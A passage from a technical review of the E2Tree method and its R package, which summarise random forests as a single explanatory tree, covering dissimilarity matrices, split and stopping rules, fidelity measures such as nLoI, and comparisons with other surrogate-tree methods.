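n · (number of trees) · (average number of observations per leaf)

With 100,000 observations, 500 trees and five observations per leaf, comparing only observations that share a leaf takes 250 million steps. Checking every pair in every tree would take five trillion. Aumon and colleagues calculated all the proximities for a million observations from a physics dataset in under a minute, excluding training time, using less than 16 gigabytes of memory. A full matrix for a million observations would need eight terabytes.

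Aumon and colleagues cover Breiman's proximity, KeRF, RF-GAP and several others, and they list weights based on leaf quality as future work. E2Tree's O fits the scheme with little change. If each nonzero position holds the square root of the leaf's weight, multiplying the lists of A and B from the earlier example position by position and adding the products gives 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1, the numerator of O_AB. Doing the same with A's list and itself gives A's total, 2.9. The program can then divide by the larger total only for pairs with a nonzero numerator. Aumon and colleagues handle the version that uses only out-of-bag pairs the same way.

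A sparse matrix saves memory by storing only the nonzero entries of O. Storing D would lose that saving, because subtracting O from one turns every zero into a one. The E2Tree package stores D, and although it starts with a sparse matrix, it converts it to a full one as it adds up the trees. Keeping O would be enough, since the sum of D over any group of observations equals the number of pairs minus the sum of O over those pairs.

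The method also saves much less computation when leaves are large. If each tree had ten leaves of equal size, an observation would share its leaf with about 10,000 of 100,000 others, and the method would still do a tenth of the work of the full comparison.

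## Growing the explanatory tree from the dissimilarity matrix

E2Tree builds a tree from D by splitting the observations so that those in the same node have low dissimilarity. *Explainable Ensemble Trees* (Aria, Gnasso, Iorio and Pandolfo, *Computational Statistics*, 2024) introduced the method for classification. Aria and colleagues, including Marjolein Fokkema of Leiden University, extended it to numerical outcomes in a preprint the same year, and *Applied Stochastic Models in Business and Industry* later accepted a revised version. Gnasso's thesis of December 2025 reprints the classification paper and the revised regression paper.

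### Choosing a split

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Train the forest and calculate D.
2. List every candidate split. Each observed value of a numerical predictor, except the largest, gives a question of the form "is it at most this value?". A categorical predictor gives one question for each way of dividing its categories into two groups, which makes three questions for three categories and 511 for ten.
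3. Put all observations in node 1.
4. Score every candidate split of the node by the average dissimilarity that would remain inside the two groups, and keep the split with the lowest score.
5. Create the two child nodes, numbered 2t and 2t + 1 if the parent is node t, and record each child's size, prediction and average dissimilarity.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each new node until a stopping rule turns it into a leaf.

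The impurity of a node is the average dissimilarity between two different observations in it:

d̄(t) = Σ d_ij / (n_t (n_t − 1))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs in the node, and n_t is the number of observations there. The score of a split is the average of the two children's impurities, weighted by their sizes:

(n_L / n_t) · d̄(left) + (n_R / n_t) · d̄(right)

Gnasso's first example uses the Iris data, which contain petal and sepal measurements for 150 flowers of three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. The 105 training flowers have an average dissimilarity of 0.734. A cut at a petal length of 1.9 cm separates 37 setosa flowers, with an average dissimilarity of 0.035, from 68 others, with an average of 0.648. The score is (37 · 0.035 + 68 · 0.648) / 105, or 0.43, so the cut lowers the impurity by 0.30. Gnasso's text at one point wrongly describes the aim as minimising O or maximising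 D, but the formulas and the program minimise D within nodes.

E2Tree's score has the same form as CART's G, and both average over pairs of observations. CART compares only the outcomes of each pair. The variance of a group is half the average squared difference between the outcomes of two members drawn at random with replacement, and the Gini impurity is the chance that two members drawn this way belong to different classes. E2Tree instead measures how rarely the forest puts the two observations in the same leaf.

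CART's and E2Tree's measures can favor different splits. A heavy recent car and a light old one may both get 20 miles per gallon. CART treats them as identical, but a forest that splits on weight and model year will usually send them to different leaves, so separating them improves E2Tree's measure. Conversely, two cars with almost the same measurements but very different fuel economy will often share a leaf. Separating them improves CART's measure but not E2Tree's, which should make E2Tree less likely to fit noise in individual outcomes.

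The pairwise score takes more computation than CART's. CART can sort the observations by a predictor and score every cut in one pass, updating a few totals as each observation moves from one side to the other. In E2Tree, each update uses the observation's dissimilarities to all the others in the node, so one pass over n observations takes about n² steps.

### When the tree stops growing

Four settings limit the size of the tree. Aria and Gnasso (2026), in *Package {e2tree}*, give these defaults for their R program:

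| Setting | Default | A node becomes a leaf when |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | it has this many observations or fewer |
| impTotal | 0.1 | its average dissimilarity is this low |
| level | 5 | it is this many splits below the root |
| maxDec | 0.01 | its best split lowers the impurity by no more than this |

The `level` setting keeps the tree readable. The `n` setting prevents splits of nodes with one or two observations, although splitting a larger node can still create leaves that small. The other two stop splitting when there is little dissimilarity left to remove. The limit of 0.1 rarely applies. Gnasso's three classification trees, for iris flowers, breast tumours and diabetes, have 37 leaves in total, and only the setosa leaf has an average dissimilarity below 0.25. In the diabetes tree, splitting the data into 24 leaves reduced the average only from 0.96 to 0.81, so even women in the same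 leaf of the explanatory tree rarely shared a leaf in the forest.

Gnasso adds further rules because the random draw of predictors gives a forest many uninformative splits. As the forest's trees grow deeper, the dissimilarities approach one, and a split can then lower their average slightly without separating different outcomes. For classification, the two children should predict different classes, and the share of correctly classified observations should be below a threshold such as 95% or 99%. In the published diabetes tree, seven of the 23 splits end in two leaves that predict the same class, which breaks the first of these conditions. The file *R/e2tree.R*, in the April 2025 version of the package, contains no such check.

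The first extra rule for regression turns a node into a leaf if its normalised error, the amount that the leaf-weight formula subtracts from 1, is at most γ = 0.05. The node's outcomes are then already close together. Gnasso calls this value conservative and reports that it gave stable, readable trees in preliminary experiments on Auto MPG and Boston house prices. The same two datasets illustrate the method, so they provide no independent test of the choice.

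The program applies a different rule from the published formula and stops splitting a node when its variance is less than 5% of the variance in the whole training set (*R/eStoppingRules.R*, 2025). The difference is large for small nodes, because the published formula shrinks the permitted error in proportion to the node's size. Under the formula, a node with seven of the 105 Iris flowers could stop splitting only if its petal lengths typically differed from their average by at most about 0.1 cm, whereas the program allows 0.4 cm.

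The other extra rule for regression is a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the outcomes in a node and checks whether the ranks tend to be higher in one child than in the other. If the difference is not significant at the 5% level, E2Tree discards the split and keeps the parent as a leaf. Without the test, the tree could separate two groups that the forest treats differently but whose outcomes are the same, because the split criterion uses only D. Discarding these splits hides any case in which the forest reaches similar outcomes by different routes, and finding such cases is one advantage of using D.

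Aria and colleagues describe a test on predicted values, but the program uses the recorded outcomes. The program tests only the best split and does not try the second best if that one fails. The 5% level is not a true error rate, because the forest used the same outcomes to form the groups that the test compares. The rule is also strict in very small nodes. When no two outcomes are equal, even a perfect separation of seven observations into three and four has a p-value of 0.057, so a node needs at least eight observations to split.

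### The Iris regression tree

Aria and colleagues' simplest regression example predicts petal length from petal width, sepal length, sepal width and species. They trained 500 trees on 105 flowers, drawing one predictor at random at each split. The forest explained 97.5% of the variance in petal length for flowers its trees were not trained on, and the explanatory tree has five leaves.

| Path | Flowers | Predicted petal length (cm) | Weight |
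|---|---|---|---|
| Petal width ≤ 0.6 | 42 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Petal width > 0.6, species setosa or virginica, sepal length ≤ 6.9 | 27 | 5.32 | 0.87 |
| Petal width > 0.6, species setosa or virginica, sepal length > 6.9 | 7 | 6.43 | 0.60 |
| Petal width > 0.6, species versicolor, sepal length ≤ 5.8 | 14 | 3.94 | 0.81 |
| Petal width > 0.6, species versicolor, sepal length > 5.8 | 15 | 4.58 | 0.87 |

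The average petal length of all 105 flowers is 3.56 cm. The first split separates the 42 flowers with narrow petals. Their petals are also very short, and the low-variance rule prevents further splits in this group. The other 63 flowers average 4.96 cm. The second split divides them by species, into 34 flowers that average 5.55 cm and 29 that average 4.27 cm. A final split on sepal length in each group shows that flowers with longer sepals also have longer petals.

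The weights come from the same formula as for the forest's leaves, so they penalise small leaves. The leaf of seven flowers has a weight of 0.60 and the leaf of 27 has a weight of 0.87, even though the variance implied by the weight is smaller for the leaf of seven (about 3% of the total variance against 4%). The weights also show which stopping rule produced the tree. Only the first leaf has a normalised error of 0.05 or less, so γ as published cannot explain why the tree stopped splitting at the other four. The variance is below 5% of the total variance in all five leaves and above 5% in all four nodes that the tree split, as the program's rule requires.

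The second split groups setosa with virginica, even though all 42 setosa flowers went to the first leaf. This happens because the program lists the possible groupings of the three species once, for the whole training set, and reuses the list at every node (see *R/split.R*). For the remaining flowers, which are all versicolor or virginica, the grouping "setosa and virginica against versicolor" produces the same two children as "setosa and versicolor against virginica". The scores tie, so the program takes whichever grouping comes first in the list.

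The children are correct, but the label could lead a reader to infer that the forest treats setosa and virginica alike, although their average petal lengths, 1.47 and 5.55 cm, are the furthest apart of the three species. The label would also send a new setosa with a petal width of 0.7 cm down the virginica branch, where it would get a prediction of at least 5.32 cm. Listing only the species present in the node would prevent both problems.

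The first split involves a more important tie. In the Iris data, every setosa flower has a petal width of at most 0.6 cm and every other flower has a larger one, so splitting on whether a flower is a setosa produces the same children as the cut on petal width. The program keeps the first of two equal scores, and petal width comes before species in the usual order of the Iris columns. Each predictor accounted for about 32% of the forest's total reduction in impurity. The program stores the best split on another predictor as a runner-up, but the published tree shows only the winner.

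Sepal width does not appear in the tree, although it accounted for about 11% of the forest's total reduction in impurity. The forest drew one predictor at each split, so sepal width was the only candidate at about a quarter of its splits. The tree is a reasonable summary of how petal length varies between the flowers, but someone who used it to list the forest's inputs would miss one of the four.

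### The accuracy claim

Aria and colleagues say one advantage of the method is that it "maintains the accuracy performance of the RF [random forest] ensemble". The package's introduction, *Explainable Ensemble Trees (e2tree)*, likewise describes a tree that "ensures the predictive performance of an RF model". Testing the claim would require the accuracy of the forest, the explanatory tree and an ordinary tree on the same new observations. Neither the preprint nor the thesis reports a test accuracy for any explanatory tree.

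The published tables allow a rough check of the tree's fit to the training data. For regression, the tree's R² on its training rows is the variance of the leaf predictions, weighted by leaf size, divided by the total variance. In the Auto MPG example, the leaf predictions have a variance of 50.9. The forest's squared error of 7.95 was 13.4% of the total variance, so the total is 59.4 and the tree's R² is 0.86. For classification, the share of correct cases in each leaf gives the tree's overall accuracy.

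| Outcome | Leaves | Tree, on its training rows | Forest, on rows it had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris petal length | 5 | R² 0.97 | R² 0.97 |
| Auto MPG fuel economy | 14 | R² 0.86 | R² 0.87 |
| Boston house prices | 16 | R² 0.88 | R² 0.87 |
| Depression in an Italian health survey | 17 | 83% correct | 84% correct |

The figures are close, but the comparison is biased towards the trees. Each leaf predicts the average or most common outcome of its own training rows, so the tree's score on those rows is too high. This overestimate is likely to be largest in leaves with few rows, such as the Boston tree's leaves of two and three districts.

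The depression tree is the best evidence for the claim. It has only 17 leaves and was trained on 6,624 cases, so its accuracy on new respondents is probably not much lower than 83%. Answering "not depressed" for everyone would be right 74% of the time. The tree also identified about 64% of the depressed respondents in its training data, the same share the forest identified in the test data. The small tree apparently came close to the forest, but an ordinary tree fitted to the recorded answers might have done as well. Gnasso does not report results for such a tree.

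For the three classification examples, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 96% for iris flowers, 94% for breast tumours and 80% for diabetes. Gnasso reports no accuracy for the forests behind these trees. In another chapter, a forest with default settings was right for 79% of diabetes patients in a test set. The diabetes tree has 24 leaves and only 537 training cases, so it would probably be right for fewer than 80% of new patients.

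Gnasso's position on prediction changed over time. The conclusion of the classification paper says the method has no predictive purposes, then a few sentences later calls it "a powerful predictive tool". The revised regression paper warns against using the tree to predict new cases and recommends the forest instead. If the forest makes the predictions, the claim is true but trivial, because the forest's accuracy would be the same with any surrogate or none.

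### The R package in 2026

Aria and Gnasso published version 1.2.0 of their package, e2tree, in May 2026. An analyst trains the forest, passes it to `createDisMatrix` to calculate D, and then passes D and the forest to `e2tree` with the four settings from the table above. The package's regression examples lower `maxDec` to one millionth, which practically switches that rule off, so the tree stops growing under the other rules. At the default depth of five, a tree can have up to 32 leaves.

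The package accepts forests built with randomForest or ranger in R. According to the guide *Using e2tree with XGBoost, GBM, LightGBM, and CatBoost*, it has also accepted boosted trees from those four programs since version 1.1.0, and the steps are the same. The package needs only the leaf that each observation reaches in each tree, which any ensemble of trees can provide. The help page for `e2tree` itself still describes the function as working only with random forests.

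The same steps produce D for random forests and boosted models, but its meaning differs. Each tree in a random forest predicts the outcome independently of the other trees, so two cars that often share a leaf are similar in the ways that the forest uses for prediction. In a boosted model, each tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it, so two cars can share a leaf in a late tree because the model has underestimated both, even if one gets 15 miles per gallon and the other 35. Aria and Gnasso warn users about this difference and report a typical average dissimilarity of 0.85 to 0.95 for forests and 0.35 to 0.70 for boosted trees. Since `impTotal` and `maxDec` are fixed amounts of dissimilarity, their defaults cannot be equally strict for both kinds of model.

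Support for boosted trees is recent, and the change log for CRAN's *e2tree 1.2.0* (2026) lists several repairs to it. Under some conditions, the package had produced a D full of zeros for GBM models without warning, which would make all observations look identical. It now rejects an all-zero D and warns the user if D comes from a different kind of model than the one supplied. According to the same log, a setting for processing large datasets in pieces previously had no effect.

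Aria and Gnasso say `createDisMatrix` is designed for datasets of 50,000 to 500,000 observations, but the function returns the full matrix, which would take two terabytes for 500,000 observations. An option to save results to disk helps with storage, but the split search still has to read the dissimilarity of every pair of observations in a node.

Version 1.2.0 also has a standard `predict` function for new observations, although Gnasso advises using the forest for them. For a numerical outcome, it returns the average and standard deviation of the training outcomes in the observation's leaf. The standard deviation does not include uncertainty about whether the tree chose the right splits.

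## Measuring how faithfully one tree reproduces the forest

E2Tree grows its tree from the forest's co-occurrence matrix O, so an obvious test is whether the finished tree implies a similar matrix, Ô. The entry in Ô for two observations is the leaf's weight if they end in the same leaf of the tree, and 0 otherwise. O holds a range of values between 0 and 1, while Ô consists of blocks of equal values and zeros elsewhere, so the two never match exactly. Aria's group has tried three ways of scoring how close they are.

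### Comparing clusters

For the regression version of E2Tree, Aria and colleagues turned each matrix into clusters of observations and compared the clusters. Their clustering method starts with every observation alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose most dissimilar members are closest, until a chosen number of groups remains. The Fowlkes-Mallows index then scores the agreement between two clusterings:

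FM = T / √(P · Q)

P and Q are the numbers of pairs that the first and second clusterings put together, and T is the number that both put together. If the first clustering splits six cars into ABC and DEF and the second splits them into AB and CDEF, then P is 6, Q is 7 and T is 4, so the index is 0.62. Identical clusterings score 1.

The index was about 0.90 on the Iris data, with five clusters, one for each leaf of the tree, and about 0.75 on Auto MPG, with 11 clusters. Unrelated clusterings score well above 0 when the groups are large, although Aria and colleagues describe 0 as the level of chance agreement. The five Iris leaves put 1,429 of the 5,460 pairs of observations together, or 26%. If the clusters from O had similar sizes, random groupings would score about 0.26, and 0.90 is a good result even against that baseline.

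The Auto MPG figure is harder to interpret. The tree in that version of the paper has 16 leaves, not 11, and seven of them have a weight of 0.00. Two cars that share one of these seven leaves have the same entry in Ô as two cars in different leaves, so clustering Ô cannot recover those leaves and merges their cars in an arbitrary order.

The index also discards most of the information in O. One pair of flowers may share a leaf in 90% of the forest's trees and another pair in 50%, but if all four flowers are in the same cluster, the index treats both pairs alike.

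### The Mantel test

The Mantel test, which ecologists often use to compare tables of distances, works on the matrices directly. It multiplies the two entries for each pair of observations, adds up the products, and checks whether the total is larger than expected if the observations' labels in one matrix were shuffled at random. The Mantel correlation is Pearson's coefficient calculated over the pairs.

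The correlation between O and Ô does not change when Ô is multiplied by a positive constant, so it can miss large errors in the size of Ô's values. For the three observations in the earlier example, O is 0.72 for A and B, 0.17 for A and C, and 0.39 for B and C. Suppose the explanatory tree has the leaves {A, B} and {C}, and the first leaf has a weight of 0.8. Ô is then 0.8 for A and B and 0 for the other two pairs, and the correlation is 0.92. If the weight were 0.08, the correlation would still be 0.92, although Ô would now imply that A and B hardly ever belong together. The test's p-value would not change either, because the total for every shuffle would be multiplied by the same constant.

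*A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (Aria, Gnasso and Iorio, May 2026) compares this with a known problem in medicine. Two instruments can be perfectly correlated even if one always reads twice as high as the other, so doctors who want to replace one with the other need to measure agreement rather than association.

### Normalised Loss of Interpretability

Their main proposal is the normalised Loss of Interpretability, or nLoI:

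nLoI = (1 / M) · Σ (O_ij − Ô_ij)² / max(O_ij, Ô_ij)

The sum runs over all M = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a pair with zero in both matrices contributes nothing. The result is 0 if the matrices are identical and cannot exceed 1. For a pair that the tree separates, Ô_ij is 0, so the term equals O_ij, the forest's co-occurrence for that pair.

| Pair | O | Ô | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.007 |
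| A and C | 0.17 | 0 | 0.172 |
| B and C | 0.39 | 0 | 0.393 |

The contributions add up to 0.572, and dividing by three pairs gives an nLoI of 0.19. About 99% of the loss comes from the two pairs that the tree separates. With a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.8, the nLoI would double to 0.38. Unlike the correlation, it therefore responds to scale.

Dividing by the larger value makes the same gap count for less when the values are high. A gap of 0.1 contributes 0.011 when the entries are 0.9 and 0.8, but 0.05 when they are 0.2 and 0.1. Aria and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their formula and a later passage are consistent with this calculation.

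The sum splits into one part for pairs in the same leaf and another for separated pairs. Separated pairs are usually far more numerous, so Aria and colleagues recommend comparing the average loss per pair in each part. In an example adapted from theirs, a forest has three equally large classes. O is 0.8 for two members of the same class, 0.4 for one member from each of two similar classes, and 0.1 for any other pair. One tree gives each class its own leaf, and another merges the two similar classes. Every leaf has a weight of 1, as in their example.

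| Tree | Average loss, same leaf | Average loss, separated | nLoI | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaves | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.147 | 0.93 |
| Two leaves | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.88 |

The nLoI is nearly the same for both trees and slightly better for the one that merges the classes. The averages show that the three-leaf tree separates observations that the forest often groups, while the two-leaf tree groups observations that the forest often separates.

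In *Introduction to e2tree*, Aria and Gnasso (2026) calculate the loss separately for pairs that share a leaf and pairs that the tree separates. For a classification tree with six leaves and 112 Iris flowers, the 1,835 pairs that share a leaf have a total loss of 37.8, an average of 0.021, and the 4,381 separated pairs have a total loss of 252.8, an average of 0.058. The nLoI is 0.047. For a regression tree with four leaves and 24 cars from the *Motor Trend* data, the average is 0.178 for pairs that share a leaf and 0.129 for separated pairs, so this tree reproduces the pairs it keeps together less well than the pairs it separates.

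It is unclear how low the averages should be. Aria and colleagues give two sets of thresholds. In one passage, a loss is high if it exceeds 0.1 for pairs in the same leaf or 0.3 for separated pairs. In another, the reconstruction is good if the losses are below 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. The package file *R/loi.R* combines these thresholds into a scale of low, moderate and high losses. On that scale, the Iris tree has a moderate loss within leaves and a low loss between them, while the car tree has a high loss within leaves and a moderate one between them. The four thresholds have no derivation. The same code also counts every pair with an Ô of 0 as separated, so it misclassifies pairs within the zero-weight leaves of a regression tree, such as the Auto MPG tree.

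### Testing the match against chance

An nLoI of 0.15 is hard to interpret unless we know what nLoI a poor tree would get. Aria and colleagues therefore shuffle the observations' labels in Ô, rows and columns together, and recalculate the nLoI. Shuffling keeps the number and sizes of the leaves but assigns observations to them at random. They repeat this 999 times. The p-value is the number of shuffled nLoIs at or below the observed one, plus 1, divided by 1,000.

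A, B and C can be arranged in only three ways, because the leaf of two can hold AB, BC or AC. These arrangements score 0.19, 0.37 and 0.54, so the chance level is 0.37. The tree has the best of the three, but with so few observations its p-value cannot fall much below one third.

To check the test, Aria and colleagues generated artificial pairs of matrices with 50, 100 or 200 observations. O had values around 0.7 within groups and 0.1 between them, and Ô had ones and zeros. When Ô's groups were random, the tests for the nLoI, the Mantel statistic and three other measures gave false positives in 2.5% to 7% of runs, as expected from 200 runs at the 5% level. The tests also had similar power. When 30% of 50 observations were placed correctly and the rest were assigned to random groups, the nLoI test detected the match 74% of the time and the Mantel test 62.5%. The case for the nLoI therefore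 rests on what it measures rather than on greater sensitivity.

Those simulations also show that the test is easy to pass. With 200 observations, every measure detected the match every time, even when only 30% of the observations were correctly placed. A tree that assigned the other 70% at random would pass. The artificial matrices did not come from forests, so the simulations check the statistics, not E2Tree.

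On real data, the results were as follows.

| Dataset | Observations | nLoI | Chance level | Below chance | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (classification) | 105 | 0.049 | 0.406 | 88% | −72.3 |
| *Motor Trend* cars (regression) | 22 | 0.144 | 0.338 | 57% | −13.0 |
| Boston house prices (regression) | 354 | 0.176 | 0.211 | 17% | −85.4 |

Aria and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for all three trees, but their formula cannot give less than exactly 0.001 with 999 shuffles. This means only that each tree beat every shuffle. The Z-score is the distance from the chance level in standard deviations of the shuffled results. Boston has the most extreme Z-score although its tree is the worst reconstruction, only 17% better than chance. With 62,481 pairs, the shuffled results vary so little (a standard deviation of 0.0004) that even a small improvement is highly significant. The Z-scores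 therefore do not rank the trees by how well they reproduce the forest.

### What happened on the Boston data

The published figures are enough to estimate where the Boston tree fails to match the forest. The weighted root mean squared error (wRMSE), another of the five measures, is the square root of the weighted average of the squared differences between O and Ô, where each pair's weight is the larger of its two entries. For Boston it is 0.892, compared with a chance level of 0.924. Values this close to 1 arise only if most of the weight falls on pairs with an entry near 1 in one matrix and near 0 in the other.

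Suppose that Ô is 1 for every pair in the same leaf. Let q be the share of pairs that the tree keeps together and m the average of O over all pairs. After shuffling, the two measures are then roughly

nLoI ≈ q(1 − m)² + (1 − q)m

wRMSE² ≈ q(1 − m)² / (q + (1 − q)m)

Setting these equal to the published chance levels gives q ≈ 0.20 and m ≈ 0.03. The unshuffled figures then imply that O averages about 0.09 for pairs in the same leaf of the tree and about 0.01 for separated pairs. The RV coefficient, which measures overall similarity regardless of scale, provides a check. By this estimate, its chance level should be 31% of its observed value, which matches the published figures (0.163 by chance, 0.518 observed).

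The Boston tree has therefore found real structure, since the houses it groups share a leaf in the forest about seven times as often as the houses it separates. But for the pairs it groups, Ô is near 1 while O is 0.09, and these pairs account for about 95% of the loss. O measures how often the forest groups two observations, whereas the leaf weights in Ô measure how similar the outcomes in a leaf are. Some mismatch of this kind is almost inevitable, because a regression forest with small leaves seldom puts any given pair together, while a readable tree needs large leaves.

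It also means that a useless tree can get a better score. If each house had its own leaf, Ô would be 0 for every pair and the nLoI would equal the average of O, about 0.03 instead of 0.176. The permutation test would detect this problem, because shuffling such a tree changes nothing. It would not detect a tree with many very small leaves of similar houses, which could have both a low nLoI and a tiny p-value. Aria and colleagues suggest that the decomposition of the loss could one day be used to set the tree's size automatically. On data like these, that could favour ever more splits.

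The thresholds fail in the same way. A tree that grouped the Boston houses at random would lose about 0.03 per separated pair, well below 0.1, so the package would describe its structure as "well-placed".

This problem does not arise in Gnasso's Iris example, where the average dissimilarity was 0.73. A tree with one leaf per flower would score about 0.27, far worse than E2Tree's 0.049. A classification forest trained on well-separated species groups most members of each species together, and a tree with a few large leaves can reproduce that grouping.

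Aria and colleagues suggest the Hellinger distance as the default single measure. It compares the square roots of the entries, which makes it less sensitive to how many zeros the matrices contain. It would still give a better (lower) score to the tree with one leaf per house, about 0.16 against the published 0.373. The RV coefficient is more useful here, because it falls from 0.960 on Iris to 0.518 on Boston and cannot give a good score to a matrix of zeros. The fifth measure, SSIM, comes from image processing and compares small windows of neighbouring cells, so it depends on the order of the rows, which is arbitrary in a table of observations.

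### Comparing predictions and predictors across twelve methods

The nLoI compares only groupings, so a tree with a low nLoI could still predict differently from the forest or split on other predictors. In a November 2026 comparison, Mairhöfer and colleagues scored agreement with the forest separately for predictions and for the predictors used. They ran 12 methods, plus an ordinary decision tree for reference, on 11 simulations with 100 repetitions each and on 67 public datasets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. On the public datasets they used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the models ten times and testing them each time on a different tenth of the rows.

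Their structural similarity score is in effect the surrogate's average split-variable distance to the forest's trees. This gives the most representative tree (MRT) an advantage, because the MRT minimises a weighted version of the same distance.

SLIM, the tree with a linear model in each leaf, reproduced the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 regression datasets. It also had the best average rank for predicting the true outcomes, ahead of the ordinary decision tree, which was trained directly on those outcomes. A plain linear model fitted to the forest's predictions was among the three closest on 14 datasets but was closer than SLIM on only three. SLIM used few splits, but the number of splits doesn't include the coefficients in its leaves. A SLIM tree with four leaves and ten predictors can have up to 40 slopes and four intercepts.

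Artificial representative trees (ARTs) were consistently the smallest. In the simulations they had three or four splits for regression and two to five for classification, while ordinary trees and trees fitted to the forest's predictions usually had between five and nine. But ARTs were also among the methods that deviated most from the forest's predictions in the regression simulations.

MRTs matched the forest's use of predictors most closely on the public datasets, especially those with few predictors and no strongly correlated numerical ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but a likely reason is that the split-variable distance treats near-copies of a predictor as unrelated, so no single tree can match a forest that divides its splits among them. In regression, MRTs reproduced the forest's predictions comparatively poorly, and Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend them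 only if matching the forest's structure matters more than matching its predictions.

The SLIM, GUIDE and MOB programs handled only numerical outcomes, so the trees compared on the classification datasets were mostly simpler ones. The inTrees method, which extracts an ordered list of rules from the forest, had the best average rank for prediction fidelity on these datasets, followed by CTree and a CART tree fitted to the forest's predictions. CTree did best on the datasets with the fewest predictors, and the CART tree did best on those with the most rows.

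These are rankings, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. ART exceeded a 24-hour limit on every run for two large datasets and on seven of ten runs for a third, and SLIM could not produce predictions in some runs on four datasets. Mairhöfer and colleagues report setting the minimum node size to 10% of the training rows, but the MRT with 330 splits came from a forest trained on only 1,000 rows. A tree could hardly grow that large under such a limit, so the forests' trees were probably much deeper than described.

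### The simulation with correlated predictors

One of the 11 simulations contained correlated predictors. It had 100 binary predictors, including five blocks of five, and any two predictors in the same block had a correlation of 0.3. The outcome was the sum of ten predictors, each with an effect of 2, plus random noise. Five of the ten were independent of all other predictors, and the other five were the first predictor in each block. Each repetition used 1,000 rows for training and 1,000 for testing.

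Mairhöfer and colleagues plot the results for this simulation in their appendix but discuss them only together with four similar simulations without correlation. Across the five, the linear model and GUIDE reproduced the forest's predictions best, which makes sense for outcomes that are mostly plain sums. MRTs and the linear model found more of the predictors that drove the outcome than most methods, but they also included the largest shares of noise predictors. Two rule-based methods, inTrees and node harvest, struck the best balance between finding those predictors and excluding noise, and they used no noise predictors.

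The design limits what can be learned about correlation. The ρ² rule for the gain of a stand-in also holds for binary predictors, so at a correlation of 0.3 a block member with no effect of its own has only 9% of the gain of the influential member. A surrogate that can choose among all 100 predictors will seldom confuse the two. The size limit matters more than correlation here. A tree with ten leaves has only nine splits, so if its leaves hold constant predictions it can use at most nine of the ten influential predictors, and an ART with four splits can use at most four.

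The forest is more likely to use the stand-ins. With an mtry of ten, about 31% of its draws contain none of the ten influential predictors but at least one of the 20 others in the blocks. The forest will often split on one of these, since even a weak stand-in tends to give a better split than pure noise. Mairhöfer and colleagues classify every predictor outside the formula for the outcome as noise, including the stand-ins. A surrogate that accurately showed the forest's use of them would therefore look worse by that classification but better on structural similarity.

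Mairhöfer and colleagues did not include E2Tree among the 12 methods, although its package accepts forests from ranger, the program they used. They may have left it out because they required each method to produce its own prediction model, and Gnasso advises against using E2Tree for prediction. Aria and colleagues calculated the nLoI only for E2Tree's own trees. Any tree's leaves define an Ô, so they could also have scored a CART tree of the same size on the same three datasets. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the match with O comes from growing the tree on D and how much any sensible tree would have achieved.

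## Whether the dissimilarity matrix solves the problem of correlated predictors

Aria and colleagues say that "a striking characteristic" of E2Tree is that it accounts for associations between predictors as well as their effects on the outcome, and they credit the dissimilarity measures for this. The claim appears in the abstract of their regression preprint and in its Iris example. It is missing from the revised abstract that Gnasso reprints in his thesis, but it remains in the Auto MPG example in the same chapter. Neither version includes a derivation or test of the claim.

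The dissimilarity matrix D partly solves the problem of correlated predictors. It adds up evidence spread across correlated predictors, which a count of split variables cannot do. But D does not show which predictors are associated or stop the explanatory tree from choosing arbitrarily between them.

### Where the claim holds

Two small trees on the six *Motor Trend* cars show the advantage. One splits only on weight, at 3,220 and then 2,470 pounds. The other splits only on displacement, at 230 and then 114.5 cubic inches. Both end with the same three leaves: the Maserati alone, the Datsun alone, and the other four cars together. If we count split variables, weight and displacement each get half the credit, and the trees have nothing in common. But O is the same as if both trees had split on weight.

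A cut depends only on the order of the observations, so if X₂ puts them in the same order as X₁, or in exactly the reverse order, a cut on X₂ can form any group that a cut on X₁ can. This holds for changes of unit, logarithms and other transformations that keep the order, even where Pearson's coefficient is well below 1. Small differences can remain after a nonlinear transformation, because CART puts its threshold midway between two in-bag values, and an out-of-bag observation between those values may fall on one side of the threshold for X₁ and the other side for X₂.

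The earlier forest of stumps is a harder test. Sixty percent of its stumps split on one of three correlated predictors (20% each on X₁, X₂ and X₃), 25% on the unrelated Z and 15% on irrelevant predictors. With the weighted split-variable distance, both representative trees still split first on Z.

E2Tree would do better. Suppose that all cuts are at zero and all leaves have the same weight. Two observations drawn at random then have an average dissimilarity of 0.5. A cut on Z leaves an average within the two halves of

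0.6 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.15 · 0.5 = 0.375

After a cut on X₁, the stumps on X₁ separate no pairs within the halves, and the stumps on Z and the irrelevant predictors still separate half of them. The stumps on X₂ and X₃ separate a share s, which for normally distributed predictors with correlation ρ is

s = 1/2 − 2(arcsin(ρ) / π)²

The average that remains is therefore 0.2 + 0.4s. The lower score wins the split.

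| Correlation among X₁, X₂ and X₃ | s | Score after a cut on X₁ | Score after a cut on Z | First split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.375 | One of the three |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.298 | 0.375 | One of the three |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.351 | 0.375 | One of the three |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.378 | 0.375 | Z |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.392 | 0.375 | Z |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.375 | Z |

The advantage shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.7, a cut on X₂ separates 38% of the pairs that X₁ keeps together, compared with 50% for an unrelated predictor. Below about 0.53, Z has the advantage.

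Other methods share this advantage with E2Tree. The shared-leaf distance also led to one of the three predictors in this forest, because it too compares groups of observations. A tree fitted to the forest's predictions also adds up the evidence. If every stump predicts +1 above its cut and −1 below it, the forest's average prediction at a correlation of 0.9 is 0.49 for observations with X₁ above zero, compared with 0.25 for observations with Z above zero. CART would therefore split on X₁, and would still do so down to a correlation of about 0.2. D improves on counting split variables, but not on surrogate trees in general.

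### What D leaves out

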